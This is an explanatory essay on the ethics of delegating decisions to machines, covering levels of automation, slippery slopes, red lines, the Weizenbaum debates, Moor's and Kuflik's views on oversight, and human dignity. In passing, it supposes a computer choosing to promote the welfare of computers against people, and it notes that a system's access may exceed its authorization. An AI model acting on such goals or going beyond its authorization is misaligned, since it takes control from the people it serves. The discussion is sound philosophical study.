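# Slippery slopes and red lines in delegating decisions to technical systems

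## What does it mean to delegate a decision to a machine?

Delegating a decision to a machine means giving a technical system the power to settle a question that a person would otherwise settle. A bank does this when it lets a program refuse loan applications, and a city does it when it lets a controller time its traffic lights. People delegate because machines are often faster, cheaper or better at the job. Most such arrangements trouble nobody, but many people think that certain decisions, such as sentencing a defendant or choosing whom to kill in war, should stay with people however capable machines become. Many also fear that people will hand over decisions in small, individually reasonable steps and end up with an arrangement that nobody would have chosen at the start. Philosophers and engineers have worked on these problems since the 1970s, and lawmakers, armies and AI companies have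 since had to take positions on them.

Automation is a broader concept than delegation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) applies the word to any function that a device performs independently and that a human used to perform, so a dishwasher is an example. Delegating a decision requires a question with more than one possible answer and a system whose answer affects what happens. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out that whoever delegates a task assigns authority and responsibility along with the work, which raises the question of who must answer for the outcome.

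People usually delegate a whole class of decisions in advance. A bank that adopts a loan program, for example, has not yet seen the applicants. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyzes delegation to an AI system as a commitment typically made before the particular problems arise, and notes that a more capable system may itself change which problems arise. Whoever delegates is therefore betting on how the system will do across all the cases likely to come up, including some that nobody had in mind.

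### Deciding, and having the power to decide

The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, first addressed the objection that computers cannot decide anything at all. He distinguished two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means only arriving at one, as when someone told to pick any card picks one. In the broad sense, it includes finding out what the options are, weighing them, and selecting one on that basis. A sceptic might grant that computers decide in the narrow sense, as a tossed coin does, but deny that they could ever do so in the broad sense. Moor's counterexample was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a weighted formula, adjusted the weights as it played more games, and eventually beat a champion.

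Moor also denied that deciding requires consciousness, arguing that a driver in heavy traffic makes many complex decisions while thinking about something else. This argument is less convincing, because the driver is still conscious, and the example may show only that not every decision needs attention. But the dispute matters less for delegation than one might expect, because people can let something that isn't conscious settle a question, as two friends do when they toss a coin for the last seat.

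Moor also distinguished the power to decide, which the coin has, from the ability to decide. Having the power means being in the appropriate situation and having the authority. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election. Moor used this point against the claim that humans are always the real decision makers because humans use the computers. Voters also use a president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. Moor wrote that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

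A system can have power without ability, as the coin does, or considerable ability without power, as MYCIN did. MYCIN was a medical program of the 1970s. A physician entered laboratory results and details such as the patient's allergies, and the program applied more than 200 rules to work out which bacteria were probably present. It then recommended a drug and could explain how it had reached that recommendation. Experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable in a preliminary evaluation, but the physician still chose the treatment. Moor also imagined a case in which people credit a machine with a decision it never made. A company spokesman announces that the computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when someone at the company chose both the percentage and the seniority rule, and the computer only worked out which employees had the least seniority.

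In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. If a program ranks 400 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top ten files, the recruiter still has all the formal power to hire, but the program has in effect rejected the other 390 applicants.

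If the recruiter then approves the program's first choice without examining it, the approval is nominal. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) says that for approval to be substantive, the person must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone more senior. The related idea of meaningful human control requires that the system respond to human reasons and that an identifiable person can answer for the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that a system's technical access may also exceed its authorization, so a written restriction does little unless procedures and technical controls enforce it.

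### How much of the decision the machine makes

Between a person deciding alone and a machine deciding alone there are many arrangements, and engineers had begun to grade them before Moor wrote. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying vehicles that people steer and operate from a distance. Operators had to work a mechanical arm through murky water and with delays in the signal. Nobody could yet build a robot to do the whole job, so the practical course was to let a computer take over short stretches of it, such as unscrewing a nut, while the operator watched and could take back control. Their scale of ten levels of automation grades how much of a decision the system makes. In the wording now most often reprinted, it runs roughly like this:

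| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if the person asks |
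| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The move from level 5 to level 6 is a bigger change than it looks, because the system no longer needs the person's agreement and acts unless the person objects. An operator who is distracted, overworked or out of the room therefore blocks the action at level 5 but permits it at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the person learns of the action afterwards, if at all.

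A high level of automation is not a fault in itself, since an airbag that waited for approval would be useless. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the levels were a response to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale didn't tell designers how to use it, but according to the book, the original paper never set out to provide that guidance.

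A single number for a whole system also hides differences between its functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Choosing corresponds to Moor's narrow sense of making a decision, and the broad sense also includes the gathering and analysing that come before it.

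A bedside monitor in a hospital reads a patient's heart rate and blood oxygen continuously without help, so it ranks high on the scale for gathering information. It also compares the readings with limits set by the staff and sounds an alarm when one falls outside them. This analysis is simple but fully automatic. The monitor neither proposes nor gives treatment, so it is at the bottom of the scale for choosing and acting. A basic infusion pump has nearly the opposite profile, because a nurse enters the dose and the pump delivers it automatically.

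Even a low level of automation can involve delegating a fairly important decision. A patient monitor never chooses a treatment, but while its alarm is silent, nurses attend to other patients and rely on it to determine whether anyone needs to look at this one. Parasuraman and colleagues note that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, nurses may stop making frequent rounds because the ward has alarms.

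*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind from the undersea work, through the car industry's levels of driving automation, to the grading of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade agents by the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their running example is an agent whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent's model and tools are the same at every level. When the user is the operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the research; the user can comment, ask for changes or pause the work, but may be unable to take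 it over. When the user is an observer, they can only monitor the agent's work.

The agent's capability is the same in every version, so the differences come from its developers. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. If they are right, improvements in machines don't by themselves justify giving them more authority, because someone chose the new level and could have chosen another.

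The highest tolerable level depends heavily on the task. One feature that Tomašev and colleagues single out is reversibility. A user can throw away a bad draft of an email, but cannot easily undo sending it, making a financial trade or deleting a database. An agent that works unsupervised on drafts may need a person's approval before it sends anything.

### Slopes and lines

A scale with ten steps can suggest that whoever takes the first will eventually take the last. A slippery slope argument is an objection based on this idea. It is made against a first step that is acceptable in itself, on the ground that taking it makes a later, unacceptable step more likely.

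Suppose a hospital is considering a program that recommends drug doses. A critic might agree that the recommendations would help patients and still object because of what they would lead to. Once the program has a good record, the critic predicts, doctors will approve its doses without looking, and managers will then ask why it has to wait for approval. Some years later it will be setting doses, and perhaps deciding when to stop treatment, with no one left who is used to questioning it. The objection depends entirely on this prediction. Call the first step A and the unacceptable one Z. The objection works only if Z is more probable when the hospital takes the first step than when it does not, or P(Z | A) > P(Z | not A). If the hospital would arrive at Z anyway, refusing A gains nothing. Even if A does make Z more probable, the hospital has to weigh that increase against the good A would do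 in the meantime.

A red line is a limit that people set in advance and commit not to reconsider case by case, whatever benefit they expect from crossing it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives a version for AI systems in which designers specify the prohibited acts beforehand and the prohibition takes priority over the model's performance or utility. In the paper's notation, if a check on a proposed action returns 1, for a serious prohibited act, the component that executes actions must not perform it, and the rule includes no term for the action's usefulness.

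The idea of a red line is older than AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces it to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. It cites the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than as something to manage. The phrase is now common in diplomacy too. AsiaOne's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports a warning that the autonomous targeting of humans by machines is a "moral red line".

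In AI policy, "red line" is used more loosely, often to mean a threshold that triggers a response, as it is in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study. The safety frameworks of AI companies contain such thresholds. If a model reaches a certain capability, the company must pause deployment or tighten its security. Unlike a red line in the strict sense, a threshold like this allows the company to go ahead once the safeguards are in place.

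The slope is a prediction about later steps, and the line is a commitment people make to stop them. One can accept either without the other. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill can draw a line there without any prediction, and someone who believes the prediction about the hospital might prefer a yearly review to a fixed limit. A line meant to stop a slope is hard to place. If the critic is right about the pressures, a line drawn at the unacceptable step may fail when the hospital needs it, but a line drawn at the first step forbids something that would have helped patients. One researcher interviewed in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* raised the same problem about timing, saying that red lines set too early could hold back beneficial development, while those set too late are useless when people need them.

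### Can it, may it, should it exist?

Disputes about delegation often go wrong because the parties are answering different questions. One person asks whether a machine can decide well, another whether it should be allowed to, and another whether anyone should build it.

Moor argued that whether a machine can decide well is largely an empirical question. The kind of evidence needed depends on the decision. If the standards are clear, as in picking winning horses, a long enough record shows whether a program is competent. For decisions with fuzzy standards, such as grading essays, it may be impossible to count correct and incorrect answers, so one has to examine the justifications offered for individual decisions. Machines' competence also changes over time. Moor reported in 1979 that computers coped badly with the ambiguities of ordinary language and were "not good punsters", but language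 models now handle such ambiguities routinely. If the only reason to keep a decision in human hands is that machines are bad at it, that reason will probably not last.

Being competent to make a decision is different from having permission to make it. A courtroom spectator may see more clearly than the judge what the right sentence would be, but still has no authority to pass it. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) argues similarly that neither evidence supporting an action nor a model's confidence gives an AI agent permission to take it. Competence may still affect permission. Moor thought permission should depend mostly on the consequences of using the machine, and reserved only the choice of basic goals and values for people.

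The question of what to build matters even if bad uses are forbidden, because technologies make some uses easier and therefore more frequent. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* calls for responsible design as well as responsible use. An explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, similarly divides red lines into limits on use and limits on behaviour. A limit on use might forbid people to deploy AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, but it would still allow systems capable of it to exist. A limit on behaviour requires developers to make a system that will not carry out such surveillance even when a user instructs it to. Feng and colleagues cite researchers who go further and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

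Building a decision system may be acceptable even when using it is not. A country could let researchers build a program that proposes prison sentences, to study how consistent the country's judges are, but forbid all courts to use it. Someone who objects even to the research probably expects the courts to adopt the program once it exists. This is a slippery slope argument, in which building the program is an acceptable first step that leads to unacceptable use. Its strength depends on how likely the courts are to follow the ban.

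## Are there decisions no machine should make, however competent it is?

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought there were decisions no machine should make, however competent, partly because of a program he had written. ELIZA, which he built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s, held typed conversations in English. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. The program searched each sentence for keywords, gave priority to the highest-ranked ones, and turned the sentence into a reply by fixed rules, without understanding the conversation. "Everybody" ranked above "I" because people who complain about everybody usually mean somebody in particular, so the program could answer by asking whom the user had in mind.

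*The Limits of Computation* recounts that people confided in ELIZA and became emotionally involved with it so quickly that its author, Weizenbaum, was startled. But the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who had his own Doctor program at Stanford, thought that automation might improve therapy, and he had patients in state psychiatric hospitals in mind, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*. Even a mediocre program might be an improvement for someone who hardly ever sees a therapist, and this remains one of the best arguments for delegating such work.

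### Right answers on alien grounds

In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people ought not to give computers tasks such as judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments. He granted that computers could make them, and might even get some of them right, but objected that they would reach their answers "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". His objection rests on a distinction between deciding and choosing, which SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short account of the book, explains. Deciding is calculation, which a programmer can in principle write down, while choosing takes judgment, which draws on emotions and other things that no calculation includes.

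In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that he had set no upper bound on the intelligence of computers. He argued that a computer gains its knowledge through experience that must differ from a human upbringing, so its intelligence will always be alien to some range of human affairs. Suppose a program awards custody of a child to the same parent a good judge would have picked, because certain combinations of income, address and age have gone well in past cases. The decision may be right, but the program has not given the losing parent a reason that anyone who had been a child, or raised one, would give.

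Weizenbaum also feared that patients who received therapy from a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects. To the suggestion that nobody could object to a program that cured patients, he replied that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the brain, also "cures" certain disorders but does terrible harm. This second argument doesn't depend on the machine's grounds, so it could succeed even if the first one failed. But it is a prediction, and his experience with ELIZA gives it only weak support, because DOCTOR's users treated the machine as a person, which is a different mistake from treating oneself as a machine.

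The book also makes a more cautious claim, that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. Most of his critics could have accepted this, because it would no longer apply once somebody found out how. They disputed the permanent version, that computers should never be given such tasks.

### McCarthy and Buchanan reply

John McCarthy, who led the artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford, had reviewed the book harshly, and the two exchanged letters in April 1976. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, answered the argument from upbringing by pointing out that people who are both deaf and blind experience the world very differently, yet many develop views of it surprisingly similar to everyone else's. The example shows that people can lack a good deal of ordinary experience and still understand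 the world, but it doesn't show that understanding is possible with none, since a deaf and blind child still has a body, gets hungry and depends on other people.

McCarthy's argument about the word "cure" was better. He said that if lobotomy destroys essential parts of a personality, then it doesn't cure people, and nobody needs to say that it cures them but does too much harm. By this reasoning, any damage that machine therapy did to patients' view of themselves would be a side effect, and doctors know how to look for side effects. McCarthy thought the work premature and supported no existing program, but he wanted Weizenbaum to explain why it would be immoral even to try to write one, given the usual medical precautions. A clinical trial would settle much of the disagreement, but it would miss the part of Weizenbaum's worry that concerned human culture as a whole, because a change in what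 everyone thinks a person is would affect the treated and untreated groups alike.

Bruce Buchanan, also at Stanford, had helped to build the medical program MYCIN. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, complained that the book left readers to work out its argument for themselves, and reconstructed it roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
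2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience no language can describe.
3. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan offered voting as a counterexample to the first premise. An election treats each voter as an anonymous unit, and people want it to. Weizenbaum's letter to McCarthy suggests an answer, although he was writing about surgeons. A surgeon has to keep a psychological distance from the patient to cut, but should still see the patient as a whole person. Election officials may do something similar while they count votes. Yet people accept machines that count votes, presumably because the people who run the election still see the voters as whole people. If that is enough, a therapy program might also be acceptable as long as a psychiatrist who cares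 about the patient remains in charge, and the permanent ban would be replaced by a requirement for supervision.

Buchanan thought human supervision was enough. He held that a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them, and that a program is less dangerous if it can show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. He also warned that Weizenbaum's view, taken to the extreme, would rank the worst human decision-maker above the best possible program. He was most distressed by a passage suggesting that the duty not to treat life as an object needs no spoken justification. He objected that the public and its legislators cannot make informed decisions about research if scientists won't give reasons for stopping it.

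Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, was a sympathetic reader who still doubted that the ban was a moral one. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), he agreed that an enormous cultural gulf would separate people from any intelligent computer. Judges and psychiatrists need to share a good deal of culture with the people they judge or treat, so he thought a computer would be the wrong choice for either job. But he called this a technical judgment. If he was right, the objection weakens as the gulf narrows, and developers have since trained language models on more human writing than any judge could read.

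### Moor's three maxims and his one limit

Moor also treated the matter as one of competence. He objected that Weizenbaum's word "bases" could refer either to a computer's internal workings or to the justifications it offers. Moor argued that internal workings different from ours are not a defect, and that a computer that outperforms people will very likely have them. A computer might also one day justify its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. This may never happen, but nothing makes it impossible. An outsider may lack information without lacking competence, and a computer can be good at treating infections even though it never catches one.

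The standards for sentencing are fuzzy, so people could establish a computer's competence at sentencing only by examining its reasons case by case. Moor thought "the computer says so" should carry no weight without this examination. His position therefore counts against careless delegation as much as against permanent bans.

Moor considered three rules that might exclude a computer from some decisions even if it passes the test, and found a counterexample to each. The first is that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. This rule has some appeal, since a computer that told people which shoe to put on first would make their lives worse however well it chose. But if a computer's diagnoses saved many more lives than doctors' did, the doctors' wish to keep diagnosing would be a poor reason to let patients die.

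People should also sometimes give up decisions they make better than a computer. Some factory work is so tedious, and some space travel so long and dangerous, that it would be kinder to use a computer and accept somewhat worse decisions. Moor was prepared to delegate a decision to the less competent party to spare the people who would otherwise have to make it, so competence alone did not settle for him who should decide.

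The rule he found most reasonable was that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. His counterexample was driving. If computers drove far more safely than people, and the accident rate soared whenever a passenger took over, there would be a strong case for cars that passengers cannot override.

These cases show that the maxims have exceptions, which is all Moor claimed. They are less useful for deciding whether a society should adopt one of the maxims as a red line. A limit that is wrong in a few cases may still be worth having if people are bad at recognising those cases, or if an interested party can always argue that the present case is an exception.

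The one prohibition Moor kept was that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are, or which take priority. These goals include promoting life and happiness, reducing suffering and seeking the truth. People judge every other decision by these goals and have nothing more basic to judge the goals by. They want computers to work for human ends, so they have an obvious reason to stop a computer from deciding, say, to promote the welfare of computers in ways that harm people.

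Unlike the rest of Moor's paper, this argument does not depend on competence. If there is no higher standard for judging basic goals, no record or justification could show that either computers or people had chosen them well. People are entitled to choose these goals because the goals are theirs. Moor thought the prohibition would do little harm, since people seldom change their basic goals, and that it left a wide range of decisions open to machines.

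### Values inside the calculation

The ethicist Deborah Johnson (2025) argues in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that this limit is impossible to keep, because of the nature of values and the way they are bound up with computer decision making. The difficulty starts with the words "which take priority", as a simple example shows.

Suppose a hospital uses a program to rank patients for kidney transplants. It gives each patient a score equal to the years of life the transplant would add, plus *w* times the years the patient has already waited. Ana would gain 12 years and has waited one, so her score is 12 + *w*. Ben would gain 6 years and has waited five, so his is 6 + 5*w*. Ana comes first if *w* is below 1.5, and Ben does if it is above. The value of *w* expresses how much fairness to those who have waited matters compared with extra years of life. No medical fact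 determines that value, and the program cannot rank anyone without it.

A defender of Moor can answer that the hospital chose *w* and the program merely applied it, but this answer holds only if somebody did choose *w*. The hospital might instead have developers train a program on twenty years of surgeons' decisions. The program would then contain some equivalent of *w* that nobody chose, that probably varies from case to case, and that nobody may be able to identify. Its ranking would determine which values take priority each time a kidney arrives, even though the hospital never asked a computer to decide that.

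Moor's limit can be partly preserved by turning it into a duty. Whoever uses such a program would have to find out which priorities it applies and be able to change them. Moor came close to this when he wrote that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent a computer is and why, given their values, it is better to use one. He expected economic pressure to discourage them from asking. The duty is also much harder to enforce than a ban, because outsiders can't tell a hospital that neglects it from one that fulfills it.

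### Describing and evaluating

The philosopher Scott Robbins draws the line according to the kind of output a machine produces. In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, Robbins (2020) starts by distinguishing three kinds of word. A descriptive term, such as "man" or "black bag", reports what is there. A thin evaluative term, such as "good" or "bad", expresses approval or disapproval and conveys almost nothing else. A thick evaluative term, such as "suspicious", both describes and evaluates. Calling a man suspicious suggests something about what he is like, perhaps that he is alone, wearing a ski mask and hanging about, and also marks him as bad.

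Robbins would restrict machines to descriptions. A camera system could label a man "solitary" and "loitering", and a person would then decide whether he was suspicious. Robbins thinks it is dangerous to let a machine apply a thick label such as "suspicious", because the machine then also determines which facts justify it. If the residents of a white neighbourhood keep reporting a man to the police as "suspicious" only because he is black, they have wronged him and should have to answer for it. When an opaque program applies the label, nobody may know the reason.

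He returned to the proposal in *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025), where he complains that work on meaningful human control has skipped a step. People have asked how to control a machine's decisions before asking which outputs it should produce at all. He gives four reasons for ruling out evaluative ones:

- Nobody can measure how effective a machine is at evaluating.
- Machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires.
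- A machine that evaluates is in a position to change people's values.
- People judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and contemporary AI cannot supply them.

The first and last reasons both depend on whether a machine can justify its decisions. That varies between machines, so neither reason could support a permanent limit. Moor's test for fuzzy standards, examining the justifications, fails only if the machine has none to offer, and MYCIN could offer them. Language models write out reasons on request, but these may not be the reasons that produced the answer, so Robbins still has a point about these models.

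The argument from moral agency could rule out some decisions for even the most competent machine, because it doesn't depend on how well the machine performs. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues similarly that a computer that has never felt pain cannot grasp the full weight of the reasons against torture, and that its decisions differ in nature from a person's even when they are no worse. A critic could accept all this and still argue that when a camera prints a word about someone and a guard acts on it, only the guard evaluates that person. On that view, the argument applies only where the output takes effect without a person's approval, or where that approval is nominal.

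The worry about changing values is harder to dismiss. Guards who see thousands of faces labelled "suspicious" will learn from those labels what suspicious people look like, perhaps without ever noticing.

Robbins's own example, "loitering", shows how difficult the line is to draw, because the word judges as well as describes. A woman waiting for a bus and a teenager leaning on the same wall may both stand there for 14 minutes, but people say that only the teenager is loitering, because they assume he has no good reason to be there. Many places also treat loitering as an offence. The developers could replace the word with "stood within five metres of the door for 14 minutes", which anyone with the recording can verify, but they would still have chosen to report this fact and not that he was laughing with a friend. If the system alerts the guard to 20 of the 3,000 people who pass, it has in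 effect picked out the suspicious ones, whatever words it uses.

Taken literally, the rule would also reach a long way into ordinary software:

| Use | Evaluative output | Descriptive replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Poor credit risk | Missed four payments in two years |
| Hiring | Strong candidate | Has six years of experience and the required licence |
| Moderating posts | Hateful | Contains a word from a published list |
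| Grading essays | B minus | Gives no source for three factual claims |

The replacements are easier to check and contest, but they are cruder and leave more work for people. A list of banned words misses most hateful posts and flags people who quote insults they have received. A platform with millions of posts a day cannot have a person review each one. The rule would also bar a chatbot from telling a student that her second draft was better than her first, though it is hard to see what harm that does.

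The checkers program Moor used to show that computers can decide poses a deeper problem for the rule, because it evaluated positions as better or worse. Robbins could reply that its scores are really forecasts of who will win, made for a goal that people had set. But a bank can say the same of a credit score, which forecasts who will repay, so the rule must either forbid the checkers program or permit the credit score. Calling a man "suspicious" does more than forecast a burglary, because it implies that others may now watch or stop him. The rule is most convincing for judgments of this kind, and for those that no later event could confirm, such as what punishment a defendant deserves. Those are close to the cases Weizenbaum began with.

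### Deferring without abdicating

These proposals all try to identify decisions that machines should not make. In *Computers in control* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Kuflik was more interested in the terms on which people hand decisions over, but he did think that some activities lose their point when a machine takes them on. If a system that knew everyone's tastes ordered the ideal birthday present for a user's mother, the gift would lose much of its purpose, which is to show that the giver has thought about her. Similarly, if a computer could solve the daily crossword faster than its owner, that would be no reason for the owner to stop doing it. The machine may do better by every measure of the result in both cases, so Kuflik took them as evidence against judging arrangements by results alone. However, both examples concern decisions about one's own life and give no direct reason to keep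 a machine out of a courtroom.

For public decisions, Kuflik first distinguished several senses of "responsible". A computer can be responsible as a cause, as a hurricane is for felling an oak, or as a part with a function, as the heart is for pumping blood. A morally accountable agent, by contrast, can give reasons, recognise that someone else's are better, apologise and make amends. Kuflik didn't rule out that a machine might one day do this, and he compared the assumption that only flesh and blood could to racism. Until then, he held, the people who design and program computers must answer for the results. (Whether it is fair to hold them accountable is the problem of responsibility gaps.) The practical question was how much people may hand over to computers without also keeping oversight, which means reviewing the machine's performance and stepping in when necessary.

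Kuflik's paper, reprinted with Moor's in Weckert's *Computer Ethics* (2007), is most useful on the maxim about overriding. A computer may be more reliable than people overall but less reliable in some situations that people can easily recognise. Kuflik imagined an airliner on automatic control approaching Los Angeles and flying straight at a mountain it is too low to clear. A pilot would be foolish not to take over just because the computer has the better record, though overriding it on a normal flight to save a little fuel might well be wrong. Kuflik therefore distinguished a general freedom to override from an override reserved for specified emergencies. Moor's argument about cars defeats the general freedom, but not the emergency override where people can reliably tell an emergency from an ordinary situation that alarms them.

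People sometimes trust a machine over the evidence in front of them. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave a 66-year-old patient in Texas a fatal overdose after an operator corrected a command in a way its programmers had not foreseen. The patient cried out in agony, but a technician insisted that the machine could not have burned him. Kuflik concluded that staff should have been ready to shut the machine down when the patient screamed, not that they should have given the radiation by hand.

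For some systems, even an emergency override may do more harm than good. Kuflik insisted that these still need what he called background oversight, in which people review the arrangement from time to time and can withdraw the computer's authority. He compared this to seeing a doctor. A sensible patient defers to a good physician without checking every prescription, but leaves if the physician is drunk or proposes something bizarre. Giving a machine authority that nobody can review or revoke, by contrast, is abdication. Kuflik thought no degree of reliability could justify it, because fallible people could never have sufficient grounds for believing that they had built something infallible. He cited a software module of only 100 lines that contained 38 million possible paths, far more than anyone could test.

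The best opposing argument is that people sometimes have good reason to restrict their own future choices. A saver who knows she will be tempted to spend locks her money away for ten years, and a government might likewise want a machine to control spending in a way that ministers cannot undo before an election. Kuflik can accept much of this, since he requires only periodic oversight, and a review every ten years would count. He cannot accept an arrangement that is never reviewed, but advocates of self-binding rarely need one.

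Kuflik believed that this requirement agreed with Moor's insistence on continuing responsibility, and he seems to be right. Moor's passengers cannot take over the driving, but their society can still take the cars off the road. Both views assume that the people who delegated a decision will remain able to judge how well the machine is making it. Kuflik mentioned one exception in passing, a later decline in those people's own faculties, but this exception may be common. If a city's engineers have not run its waterworks by hand for thirty years, the council can still switch the computer off, but there may be no one left who can tell the council when it should.

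## What do we owe to human dignity and a shared culture when we delegate?

Kuflik's periodic reviews protect people from machines that decide badly. But some people would object to a machine judge even if every review found its sentences correct, often by appealing to human dignity. The idea owes most to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price has an equivalent that can replace it. If a farmer's tractor burns and the insurer supplies another just as good, the farmer has lost nothing that matters. A person has no equivalent, so the birth of a second child does not make up for the death of the first.

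Kant also held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because people use one another as means every day. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, but the driver agreed to do the job, earns a wage and can resign.

### The hijacked aircraft

German courts enforce a version of this rule. The 1949 constitution declares human dignity inviolable, and judges take this to mean that the state may not treat anyone as a mere object, a test known as the object formula. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act. Its most controversial section, as Möller (2006) explains in *On treating persons as ends*, let the Minister of Defence order the shooting down of a passenger plane that hijackers were about to use as a weapon.

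In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the German Federal Constitutional Court struck the section down. The passengers and crew of such a plane are helpless. The hijackers already treat them as objects, and the court held that the state would do the same if it killed them as a means to save others. It considered several replies:

- **The passengers accepted the risk when they boarded.** The court dismissed this as a preposterous fiction.
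- **They will die in a few minutes anyway.** The court answered that a life has the same protection however little of it remains. It added that people on the ground can rarely be sure what is happening on board.
- **They have become part of the weapon.** To think this, the court replied, is to regard people as part of a thing.
- **The state must protect the people on the ground.** It must, but only by means that the constitution permits.

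The second reply is the hardest to answer. Suppose the plane is heading for a stadium with 5,000 people in it, and the 150 people on board will die in five minutes whatever the state does. Shooting the plane down shortens 150 lives by five minutes each and saves 5,000. The court's remarks about uncertainty don't help here, because its main answer would stand even if everyone knew the facts. Anyone who thinks the state should save as many lives as it can will find this very hard to accept. In return, citizens get a guarantee that no law will permit the state to kill them merely because they are in the wrong place.

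The court did not object to killing as such. If only the hijackers are on board, it held, shooting them down respects their dignity, because the state is holding them responsible for what they have chosen to do, and they can still turn the plane away. (The whole section was void anyway, because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.)

The ruling shows that a human decision can violate dignity too, since a minister would have given the order. The object formula is therefore not an objection to machines in particular. A program that sends parking fines doesn't call into question anyone's standing as a person, and a motorist who gets one can contest it. People who say machine verdicts turn defendants into objects need a further argument.

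But the ruling does bear on delegation in another way, because whoever delegates a decision settles a whole class of cases beforehand. The court decided only what parliament may authorise in advance, and left open how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway. A minister might break the law in an emergency and then stand trial for it, but a program that shot down planes whenever that would save more lives would need the advance authorisation that the court refused. The German Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, goes further in its report *Humans and Machines* (2023). In German law, weighing consequences can never by itself determine what is lawful, and the council infers that there are limits to what the state may delegate to algorithms. These limits rule out programs that trade some people's basic rights for other people's benefit, but they leave open most of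 what a machine might decide about benefits, permits or taxes.

### A correct verdict that nobody stands behind

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) begins a further argument with recognition respect, a term Stephen Darwall introduced in 1977. Showing it means giving some fact about a person proper weight when deciding what to do. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the example of respecting a dentist by taking into account that she is a dentist. Recognition respect for someone as a person means letting the fact that they are a person limit what one does to them. This differs from admiration, so a judge who finds a burglar contemptible must still hear him out, and must not lengthen his sentence beyond what he deserves just to frighten others.

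Susienka then claims that some decisions affect a life so deeply that respecting the person requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision as well as get it right. Bearing that weight means endorsing the decision as one's own judgment, aware of what it will do to this particular life. A judge, for example, has to be able to think "I am doing this to him" when sentencing a man to life in prison.

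Susienka argues that an AI system cannot bear the weight of a sentence or a diagnosis. It has no self-consciousness, and it cannot go to prison or lose a child, so it does not share the vulnerability that makes these decisions terrible. A clerk who only reads out the system's verdict doesn't bear that weight either. The defendant therefore lacks someone who does, even if the machine passes exactly the sentence a good judge would have passed. Susienka confines the argument to high-stakes decisions, and mainly to those where one person already has duties to another, as doctors have to their patients and judges to defendants.

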